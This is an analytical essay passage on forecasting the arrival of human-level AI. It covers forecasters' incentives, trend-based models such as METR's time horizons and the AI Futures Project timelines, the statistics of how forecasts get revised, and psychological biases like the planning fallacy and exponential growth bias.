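AI companies have reasons to name early dates. A company that expects AGI in two years can ask investors for more money than one that expects it in twenty, and it can recruit people who want to be there when it happens. The press will also report the date. Marcus infers such a motive from Musk's errors, which he says always go in the direction that raises the price of Musk's shares. But someone who sincerely expected too much would make the same errors, so the errors alone don't show whether Musk was sincere.

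Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who runs an AI research programme at Cambridge, suggested to Fortune (2025) that AI companies may attract people who are already very optimistic about current methods. In that case, their staff would predict early dates even without adjusting their forecasts to please investors.

Forecasters don't need a financial interest in AI to predict an early date. The AI Futures Project has no AI to sell, and Brundage made his bet after leaving OpenAI. He gave Marcus ten-to-one odds, agreeing to donate $20,000 to charity if he loses, while Marcus donates $2,000 if Brundage wins. Those odds make sense only if Brundage was at least 91% sure of winning. The money matters less than it seems because it goes to charity whoever wins, but Brundage still risked his reputation on a very confident forecast.

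Publicity may affect how firmly companies state their forecasts. Greenblatt noticed that Anthropic had worded the same forecast in several ways. In a blog post, Anthropic said it "expects" powerful AI by early 2027 and cited an essay by Amodei. But Amodei wrote in the essay only that it "could come as early as 2026" and might take much longer, and Anthropic's formal submission to the government said such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The blog post, which was written for the general public, had the most definite wording. That would fit with publicity rewarding confidence, though this is a single case and may have been careless editing. Anthropic also made a firmer claim in the submission, that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029.

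A better test would compare the dates that leaders give in public with those they use in private. In 2025 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave March 2028 as the company's goal for automated AI research. He said that OpenAI really did plan around such dates but might be quite wrong about them. If OpenAI does plan around them, it didn't invent the date for investors. But outsiders have only the company's word for that, and a goal can be earlier than the date a person expects.

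Critics have incentives too. Luu thinks that Zitron's anger draws readers and that people cite him because he seems to have checked the numbers. Marcus had 50,000 subscribers by the start of 2025. His offers to bet Musk a million dollars suggest that he believes what he writes, but a public challenge to Musk is also good publicity.

The pressure on academics and other experts is more likely to be towards caution. Someone who warns of superintelligence by 2027 and is wrong will look foolish once the date passes, whereas predicting a distant date carries little risk. There is little direct evidence that this pressure changes their forecasts. AI researchers published fewer forecasts after the founders' predictions failed, perhaps from embarrassment, but by then they also knew how hard the problem was.

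Critics can also build a good record easily by predicting that AI won't reach human level yet, as Caplan's winning bets suggest. If human-level AI arrives ten years from now, a critic who predicts every January that it won't arrive that year will be right nine times out of ten, and a company leader who always predicts the opposite will be wrong nine times, even if neither knows anything about AI.

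## Forecasts built from trends and models

Company leaders and critics who name a date seldom explain how they reached it. Other forecasters calculate a date from something they can measure, such as the speed of computers or the length of the tasks AI can complete. They work out how fast it is growing and assume that human-level AI will arrive when the measure reaches a certain value. Readers can check each assumption in these calculations separately.

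### From a trend to a date

Suppose AI can complete tasks that take a person one hour, and this length doubles every four months. Suppose also that a machine able to complete 1,000-hour tasks (about half a working year) would count as human-level. The length would have to grow a thousandfold, which takes about ten doublings (2¹⁰ is 1,024), so the machine would arrive in about 40 months. In general, the wait is the doubling time multiplied by log₂(threshold length ÷ current length).

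If the threshold should be 10,000 hours instead of 1,000, the forecast date is 13 months later, because a tenfold increase takes about 3.3 more doublings (log₂ 10).

| Threshold | Wait if the length doubles every 4 months | Wait if it doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 40 months | 80 months |
| 10,000 hours | 53 months | 106 months |
| 100,000 hours | 66 months | 133 months |

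Here, a tenfold error in the threshold changes the forecast date much less than a doubling time of eight months instead of four, which adds 40 months. But tolerance for such an error helps only if some value of the measured quantity corresponds to human-level AI. If none does, the formula still produces a date, but not one for the arrival of human-level AI.

### Computing power and the brain

The oldest forecasts of this kind were based on computer speed, with the human brain as the threshold. In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec estimated how much computing it would take to do the work of the retina, then scaled the figure up to the whole brain. Kurzweil (1999) multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second. Bostrom (1998) used a range, from a low figure based on Moravec's method to a high one based on a count of signals between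 neurons.

| Forecaster | Calculations per second in a brain | Date for matching hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | Supercomputer by 2010, personal computer by 2030 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ | 2004 to 2008 for the low figure, 2015 to 2024 for the high one |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $1,000 computer by about 2020 |

Bostrom's high figure is a thousand times his low one, or ten doublings. If computer speed doubles every 18 months, ten doublings take 15 years, which accounts for most of the spread in his dates.

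The forecasts for large machines were accurate. Supercomputers passed 10¹³ calculations per second by 2002 and 10¹⁷ in 2018. The cheap computer Kurzweil forecast was late, since a graphics card at that price in 2020 was still roughly a hundred times too slow. In 2018 the fastest computer exceeded all these estimates of the brain's computing power, but no program could hold a sensible conversation on an unfamiliar subject. Computing power does not supply missing ideas, so a 1988 chess program running on a 2018 supercomputer would have played better chess but would not have learned English.

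Bostrom expected neuroscientists to find out how the brain learns, so that programmers could copy it. Instead, researchers found most of the ideas behind today's AI by experimenting with artificial neural networks. Faster computers helped, because networks that had been impractical for decades began to work well once they could train large ones. Hardware therefore affects how quickly researchers find ideas, but forecasters can't tell from the brain's processing speed when researchers will find the right ones.

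In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to allow for this in a report on "biological anchors". She estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ calculations per second, but she forecast the total computing needed to train a machine. Her lowest anchor was the computing a brain does in about thirty years of life, or roughly 10⁹ seconds, which comes to 10²⁴ calculations. Her highest was all the computing done by nervous systems during evolution, about 10⁴¹ calculations. She also assumed that better methods would steadily reduce the amount required. Her median date for AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did was about 2050, and two years later she moved it to about 2040.

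Cotra's anchors differ by 17 powers of ten, so her date depended heavily on how she weighted them. By 2022, companies had passed her lowest anchor, 10²⁴ calculations in a training run, without producing the kind of machine she was forecasting, though she had given that anchor little weight. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that a machine designed differently from a brain may need far more or far less computing, so figures from biology can't determine the date.

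### METR's time horizon

Forecasting from a trend in what AI can do avoids part of this problem, because the trend already includes the gains from new ideas. The most influential trend is METR's time horizon, which the worked example above imitates.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled programmers to complete software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI system six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success, p, to the human time, t. The curve has the form p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵇ), where h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is one half, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a system with a 50% horizon of 20 hours has an 80% horizon of 5 hours.

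The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an AI system works on it. When AI succeeds, it is usually several times faster than a person. A 50% horizon describes the average success rate on tasks of that length, and the rate can vary widely from task to task. On tasks of roughly two hours, which is about GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest.

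*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which introduced METR's measure, reported that the best horizon was about 50 minutes and had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The pace then increased. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put it at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth in a year, and reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models.

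Going from 27 hours to 1,000 hours takes 5.2 doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, AI would complete 1,000-hour tasks in mid-2028. If each takes the original seven months, that would happen in late 2029. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January 2026 update, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer rapidly increase the share of computing they spend on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). METR's latest figure shows no slowdown yet.

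The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that people had completed only five of its 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, and that it had estimated the times for the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler recalculated the trend, treating the human times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 either way. At the latest growth rate, an error that large would shift a forecast date by only about four months.

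However, doubling the time a task takes humans doesn't always make it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI, while difficulty rose steadily with task length outside that range. Extending AI's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the growth before 2025 look more impressive than it was, but it doesn't explain the fast growth since then, which involves longer tasks.

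### Test tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks, like those in other benchmarks, are tidier than most work. METR warns that a two-hour task is one that would take two hours for a newcomer, not for someone who already knows the project. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked AI systems to design new tests for it, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. AI systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

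Results from inside AI companies are much lower than METR's. OpenAI reported that in October 2026 its agents completed without help about 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares such figures with extrapolations of METR's trend. He finds that at 80% success, the extrapolated horizon is 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google.

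If the 33-fold gap stayed the same, it would amount to a delay of only about 18 months, or five doublings at the latest rate. But Naam finds that the horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies. If that continues, the gap will keep widening, and METR's trend will predict when AI will succeed at test tasks but not at ordinary research.

Forecasts of the horizon have been both too low and too high. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that it would be 24 hours at the end of the year. In February, METR measured about 12 hours for a new Anthropic model, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. By March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, thought 24 hours was no longer very plausible and guessed over 100. METR's November figure of 27 hours is much closer to her January forecast, which may not have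 needed revising, though the comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks in between.

### The forecasts behind *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project uses such trends in more elaborate models, which also allow AI to speed up its own development. Its forecasts cover several milestones that readers often confuse:

- **Automated Coder** is AI that a company would keep in preference to all its human programmers.
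- **Superhuman AI Researcher** is the same for all its human researchers, even if they were the best in the world.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI** (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. This is what the group means by AGI, and it is stricter than most definitions but a little short of Good's superintelligence.

The group's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, used two models. One extended the time horizon trend, while the other extended a benchmark trend and estimated how long the remaining gaps would take to close. They gave median dates of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly harder milestone than Automated Coder. Lifland's own median was 2030 because he thought the models might be wrong or leave something out.

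| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | TED-AI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | TED-AI | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | TED-AI | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
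| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Both men moved their dates later during 2025. AI Futures Project attributes Lifland's move in July to corrections to the model and to evidence of "downlift", or AI making people slower. METR had just published an experiment in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. In November he got later dates again from a new model. Kokotajlo moved his date in August after a conversation with Greenblatt, who had thought AI could plausibly reach an eight-hour horizon by then. Progress had been faster than before 2025, but not fast enough to reach that horizon.

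In April 2026 AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier. New models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had stayed on the faster trend, so it shortened its estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his threshold for an Automated Coder from an 80% horizon of three years to one of one year, because a new Anthropic model had impressed him. At a four-month doubling time, cutting the threshold to a third brings the date forward by about six months.

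By August the group wanted to rely less on the time horizon. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that they didn't know which horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any would. They added a method based on revenue and another based on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

The uplift calculation uses Kokotajlo's estimates of 2 for present uplift and 20 for an Automated Coder. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the group subtracts 1 and assumes that the remainder doubles every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028. The starting figure is very uncertain. A METR study had found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, probably an underestimate, while Anthropic's staff reported 4. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to about May 2029, and starting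 from 4 moves it to about September 2027.

All three methods gave similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence because the same people chose the inputs for each method, and they acknowledged that they might unconsciously have favoured numbers that fitted their existing views. In August they also clarified that their dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Some of them had not assumed this before, which may explain a small part of the change since April.

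### Grading the scenario's pace

The group also checks how fast events are moving compared with the *AI 2027* scenario. A pace of 50% means that something the scenario expected after ten months took twenty. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated an overall pace of about 65%.

In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to reaching superintelligence during 2027, between 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the same progress would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected it later still, from mid-2028 to mid-2030, because they thought growth in computing power and staff would slow.

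The individual grades varied a lot. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario at the end of 2025, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 74.5% in mid-2025, short of the predicted 85%. The time horizon was growing at 104% of the predicted pace compared with a typical run of the group's model, but at only 66% compared with the curve the group had published, which contained an error.

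The summary figure also depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category, while averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%. In August, with more data, the group put the pace at 70 to 90%. The scenario, which many people had considered wildly optimistic, has therefore been only a little too early so far. However, most of the steps it predicted for the period before 2027 were modest, and its boldest forecasts are not yet due.

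### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The largest revision followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

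Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the main public evidence that Anthropic's progress has sped up, an index that combines many benchmark scores. Anthropic's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

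Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and gave TED-AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August Kokotajlo, who forecast the earliest dates, had given the Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland and colleagues also took METR's estimate to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Their most aggressive model, less than three months earlier, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

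They arrived at 2027 or 2028 by several methods. They got late 2027 by extending Anthropic's figures on how much research is done by AI, and mid-2028 by extending its staff's reports of how much AI speeds them up. When they kept only the runs of their main model that matched a speed-up of 1.7, the median was February 2027.

These forecasts assume "no substantial deliberate slowdown". If governments or companies hold AI back, the forecasts will be untested rather than wrong. The same article urges companies to pause, so the forecasters themselves hope for a slowdown.

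### Doubts about the evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which findings depended on the removed evidence. It also said that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that the removed parts include the reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. Outsiders therefore have to take the 80% figure on trust, although the new forecasts rely on it.

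A calculation by Cotra helps check whether the claim is plausible. She reasons that progress comes from more computing power as well as better methods, so doubling overall progress requires methods to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times. She raises this to about ten times because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

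The economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, at first accepted this reasoning but then changed his mind. He calculates that if AI made researchers even seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI, which he doubts its staff would accept. OpenAI's researchers said they would give up about 40% of their colleagues, which by his calculation implies that AI makes them only 1.3 times faster. But OpenAI asked them to compare its newest AI with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI, so his figure leaves out the help that GPT-5.2 already gave.

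Tadepalli's other explanation is faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. METR ruled out such growth for training, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, but Tadepalli says it did not rule it out for experiments. If computing power for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, progress would speed up by a factor of about 1.24 without any extra help from AI. Tadepalli also argues that the assessment concerns AI research, while many people who expect superintelligence later think the obstacle is gathering data and experience in other fields. These objections make the 2027 forecasts much less secure, though they don't show that AI's contribution is small.

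### Whether the revisions were predictable

A good forecaster may revise her estimate often, since new evidence should change minds, but she should not know beforehand which way the next revision will go. Suppose she gives superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving by 2035 and is about to read a report that is equally likely to move her to 60% or to 20%. The average of those is 40%, so she should stay at 40% until she reads it. If she thought the report had a 75% chance of moving her to 60%, the average would be 50%, and she should say 50% before opening it.

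The rule applies to the average revision, so revisions in one direction can be more common if those in the other are larger. Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 3% chance of arriving each year, which makes a 26% chance within ten years. If AI doesn't arrive in the first year, the chance for the same deadline falls to 24%, and if it does, the chance rises to 100%. Her forecast falls in 97 cases out of 100, but the average is still 26%. A series of small revisions towards later dates can therefore be consistent with the rule, but a long series towards earlier dates is harder to reconcile with it.

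FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* collected repeated forecasts from 15 sources, including Kokotajlo, Lifland, Amodei and the users of Metaculus. From 2023 to early 2025, most dates moved earlier. During 2025, every date that changed moved later except Todd's. Between January and April 2026, every forecaster who changed a date moved it earlier.

These people were reading the same news, so the record contains something like three independent observations rather than dozens, and their agreement is less suspicious than it looks. In one clear breach of the rule, the FutureSearch article admitted in April 2026 to a feeling about the direction of the next update, while noting that such a feeling is a reason to update at once. The AI Futures Project's next two revisions did move earlier.

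The records of individuals go back further. Lifland moved his median for AGI earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, from 2060 to 2031. He started with a late date partly because he thought people interested in AI were biased towards early ones, and in 2022 he wrote that he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks. Kokotajlo moved his forecast earlier four times between 2018 and 2022, later three times up to January 2026, and earlier three times since then, counting the small steps of late 2025 as one and ignoring changes of milestone. Those ten moves changed direction only twice. Ten coin tosses would switch between heads and tails two times or fewer about 9% of the time, so this is weak evidence that he tends to move too little at first and then has to move again in the same direction.

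The November revisions support this criticism most strongly. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving itself), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) was surprised that METR's finding surprised anyone. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5, while Greenblatt had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz argues that many people were only making changes they should have made months before. Forecasters had some reason to wait, since a company's figures about itself deserve less trust than an outside assessment.

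Mowshowitz still thinks some people are now overreacting, and he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at slightly below even. Tadepalli calls the updates "suspiciously asymmetric". He notes that Google has caught up in public models without showing anything like Anthropic's reported acceleration, which ought to move dates later. If he is right that forecasters reacted too strongly in November, their next revision should be towards later dates, and anyone who already expects that revision has reason to make it now.

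## Habits of judgement that make dates too early or too late

Two people can read the same evidence about AI and still name dates decades apart, partly because people make predictable mistakes when they think about the future. Even forecasters who have nothing to sell and don't hope that AI will save them from death can make these mistakes. Psychologists have measured several since the 1970s, and found that some would make dates too early and others too late. But most of the experiments involve everyday tasks, such as handing in an essay, so the same mistakes may not affect forecasts of AI.

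### Planning one's own work

The planning fallacy is the tendency to believe that one's own project will go as planned, even when one knows that most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students in Canada to predict when they would hand in their final-year theses, and to give best-case and worst-case dates.

| Assumption | Average prediction | Students who finished by then |
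|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 days | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 days | 29.7% |
| Everything goes poorly | 48.6 days | 48.7% |

The students took 55.5 days on average, and just over half missed even their worst-case date. The true average was longer, because the calculation leaves out four students who had not finished two semesters later. The predictions were still useful for comparing students, since those who predicted later dates generally finished later.

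A second group predicted when they would finish everyday tasks. On average, they expected school assignments to take 5.8 days and chores such as fixing a bicycle to take 5.0 days, but the assignments took 10.7 days and the chores 9.2. They met about 40% of their predicted dates, though they had felt at least 70% sure of meeting them.

To find out why, Buehler and colleagues had other students think aloud while they made a prediction. Plans for the work made up 71% of their thoughts, possible problems 3%, and past problems 1%. The students could remember earlier delays when asked, but they blamed their own delays on more temporary causes than the ones they gave for their friends' delays. According to *Backward planning*, researchers have since found the same bias in many personal, academic and work-related tasks.

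The founders of AI research were predicting their own work, so the planning fallacy may well have affected them, but it probably can't explain the size of their errors. The students took about 1.6 times as long as they expected to finish their theses and 1.8 times as long to finish the smaller jobs, while Simon and Newell predicted a computer chess champion within ten years and it took forty. The founders were also trying to build the first thinking machine, whereas the students had written essays before.

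The planning fallacy might also contribute to the early dates given by people who try to build general AI, although people who already expect it soon are more likely to take up such work. None of the experiments tested AI researchers, so the fallacy's effect on AI forecasts remains a reasonable guess.

Most people who answer surveys or enter forecasting tournaments are predicting what others will do, and they may escape this bias. In their last study, Buehler and colleagues asked 123 students to predict when someone else would finish a one-hour computer exercise. The people doing the exercise expected to take 5.5 days and took 6.8. The observers predicted 8.5 days, which was too long, and were about four times as likely as the people doing the exercise to mention possible problems.

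The observers in the study by Buehler and colleagues relied partly on how long earlier assignments had taken, and this one happened to go faster, so the researchers did not conclude that observers always expect delays. Similarly, someone who judged AI by its slow progress in earlier decades would have named dates that were too late once progress sped up. People can also be too pessimistic about their own work. Wilbur Wright said that flight was fifty years away while he was building the aircraft himself.

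### Convincing stories and missing steps

Two events together can never be more likely than one of them alone. People who judge the combination more likely commit the conjunction fallacy. In research published in 1983, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Their average answer was 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance of both the same suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high.

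The added detail seems to mislead people by supplying a cause. In another experiment, 58% of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. Only 29% made the mistake when the question was about one man having had a heart attack and a second, unrelated man being over 55.

In *Conjunction Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky applies the finding to futurists, who often add many details to their predictions. A scenario such as *AI 2027* is less likely to come true in full than any single event in it, so a reader who finds the whole story convincing may give its early date too much weight. Kokotajlo and Lifland avoided the simplest form of this mistake by publishing separate median dates for AGI, both later than 2027. A detailed story about a war that halts chip production could make a late date seem likely in the same way.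 The bias probably favours early dates overall, because people write more stories in which a thinking machine arrives than ones in which it doesn't.

Yudkowsky argues by analogy, and psychologists disagree about the original finding. Collins's *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* describes the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's objection that such biases can disappear when people are asked how often something happens instead of how probable it is. It is easy to ask this about heart attacks, but superintelligence will arrive at most once, so a forecaster would have to imagine a hundred possible futures and count those in which it arrives.

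AI forecasts do contain something close to a conjunction error. A machine that can do every task can also do every occupation, yet researchers in AI Impacts' surveys expected machines to be able to do every task decades before they could do every occupation. As in Istanbul, different people answered the two questions, and their answers break the same rule of probability. The cause is probably different, since neither survey question included a story.

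A forecaster can also make a date too early by judging each step of a plan separately. Suppose human-level AI needs five independent advances and each has an 80% chance of arriving by 2040. Each is likely, but the chance of all five by then is 0.8⁵, or 33%. For an even chance of all five, each would need to be about 87% likely. Tversky and Kahneman warn that thinking in scenarios encourages this error, because a plan succeeding through a series of likely steps is easier to picture than the many unlikely ways it could fail.

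Forecasters can also leave out a step altogether. For example, forecasts based on the brain's computing power assume that nobody will need new ideas to program the computer, and Armstrong and Sotala found that the forecasters often gave no argument for this assumption.

However, multiplying the probabilities of the steps can make a date too late. If one advance brings the other four with it, the chance of having all five is 80%, not 33%. This happened in the 2022 forecasting tournament, when better language models raised several test scores together. There may also be more than one way to build the machine. With three independent routes, each with a 33% chance of success by 2040, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.67³, or 70%.

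### Growth that doubles

When something grows by doubling, people usually underestimate how large it will become. The table compares a quantity that doubles every four months with two straight-line guesses.

| Months | Doubling | Adding 1 each time | Adding 3 each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 12 | 8 | 4 | 10 |
| 16 | 16 | 5 | 13 |
| 20 | 32 | 6 | 16 |

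Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every four months, and a machine will count as human-level when the quantity reaches 32. That will take twenty months. Someone who adds 1 every four months instead of doubling will expect the quantity to be 6 by then and to reach 32 only after 124 months, so their forecast will be more than eight years too late.

The psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria first measured this mistake in 1975. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that 90% of the participants gave less than half the correct answer and two thirds gave less than a tenth of it. According to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, people typically behaved as if the exponent were less than a fifth of its real size, and showing them more of the series did not help. In the example, they would treat five doublings as one at most and expect no more than about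 2 after twenty months, a worse forecast than a straight line would give.

The wording of a question can greatly change people's estimates of exponential growth. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, asked 227 people, nearly all of them students at Swiss universities, to estimate without a calculator how many cases of a disease a country with 974 cases would have after 30 days. The correct answer was about a million. When the question said that cases grew by 26% a day, the median guess was 15,000 and 90% of the guesses were too low. When it said that cases doubled every three days, which is the same rate, the median was 256,000 and 67% were too low. For a slower disease that doubled every eight days, the median guess was slightly too high.

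Knowing about the bias does little to prevent it. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* also found that over 80% of these students thought most of the others had guessed too low. Education helps only somewhat. In a test about economic growth described by Econlib (2009), about 90% of participants underestimated the total, though experts underestimated it less. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* notes that even people with advanced training in mathematics make the mistake.

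A straight-line guess can also be too high at first, as the last column of the table shows. Someone who adds 3 each time expects the quantity to reach 4 after four months, when it takes eight, and 32 after about 41 months, when it takes twenty. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* reports this pattern in an experiment from early in the pandemic. Participants guessed the number of cases on each of the previous five days, and their average guesses formed nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. They were guessing about the past, but the same habit applied to the future would make near dates too early and distant dates too late, as Novella says people's dates tend to be.

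It is less clear that this bias has affected recent forecasts of AI. In spring 2026, the median expert on the LEAP panel expected the METR time horizon at 80% success to grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year. If the horizon had kept doubling every four months or so, as the AI Futures Project estimated at the time, it would have reached five or six hours. The panel's lower forecast looks like the mistake in the experiments, but the panellists could use calculators, and they may have expected growth to slow.

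Expecting a slowdown is often sensible, because most things that double eventually stop, as Alvin Toffler's curve of ever-faster travel did. Schonger and Sele gave their students a fixed rate of growth, whereas AI forecasters have to judge whether a trend will last. Todd blamed his own errors mainly on the difficulty of judging this. Forecasters today also usually describe METR's trend by its doubling time, the form that Schonger and Sele's students handled best.

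### When experts can be trusted

Armstrong and Sotala draw on work by James Shanteau and by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein to list the conditions that let experts in some fields overcome biases. Experts tend to judge well when they perform the same task many times, quickly learn whether they were right, and can divide the problem into parts to analyse objectively. Their judgement tends to be poor when each case is unique and the results come late or never.

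*Overconfident Pessimism* points out that weather forecasters learn every week whether their predictions were correct, and credits this for their accuracy. Someone who predicts the date of human-level AI lacks this feedback, because the event has never happened and the forecaster may die before it does. Armstrong and Sotala found only one condition that clearly favours AI forecasters, which is that people expect them to make some errors.

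Without feedback, a forecaster can habitually name early or late dates for a whole career. If many experts with the same training reach opposite conclusions, their training can't be what led them there, and outsiders have no good way to choose between them.

Forecasters do get feedback on narrower questions, such as next year's benchmark scores, and the machine-learning researchers in Jacob Steinhardt's contest had improved by its second year. Armstrong and Sotala note that simple formulas often beat experts on tasks where experts do badly. This fits the 2022 tournament, in which individual participants did no better than rules such as extending the current trend.

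### Steady work and new ideas

Even an unbiased forecaster will do better on some problems than on others. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", progress that comes from plenty of work and money, from "insight", which needs an idea that nobody has had yet. They think people predict grind fairly well. Video games, for example, take a lot of creative work and often come out late, but their announced dates are rarely absurd.

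They add that managers estimate a project's length well if they aren't directly involved in it, citing an experiment by Buehler and colleagues that does not support this. Observers in the experiment erred in the opposite direction from the people doing the exercise, but were no more accurate. They missed the real finishing time by 2.7 days on average, compared with 1.8 for the people doing the exercise, a difference that could be due to chance.

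It is much harder to predict when an insight will come. Armstrong and Sotala observed in 2012 that mathematicians seldom try to predict when famous open problems will be solved. Their examples were the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, and P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. A reader of *Overconfident Pessimism* suggested that a solution is probably far off if even much easier problems of the same kind look far from solved, and thought this was true of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had a proof of the hypothesis, with the help of AI, in November 2026, but P versus NP is still open.

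It may be harder to predict when human-level AI will arrive than when either problem would be solved, because mathematicians knew exactly what they had to prove. AI forecasters don't know whether any ideas are missing, or which ones. Armstrong and Sotala would accept a forecast based on grind only if the forecaster makes a good case that grind is enough. One of the few that met this standard was based on a proposal to scan a human brain in detail and simulate it on a computer, which would copy intelligence without anyone having to understand it.

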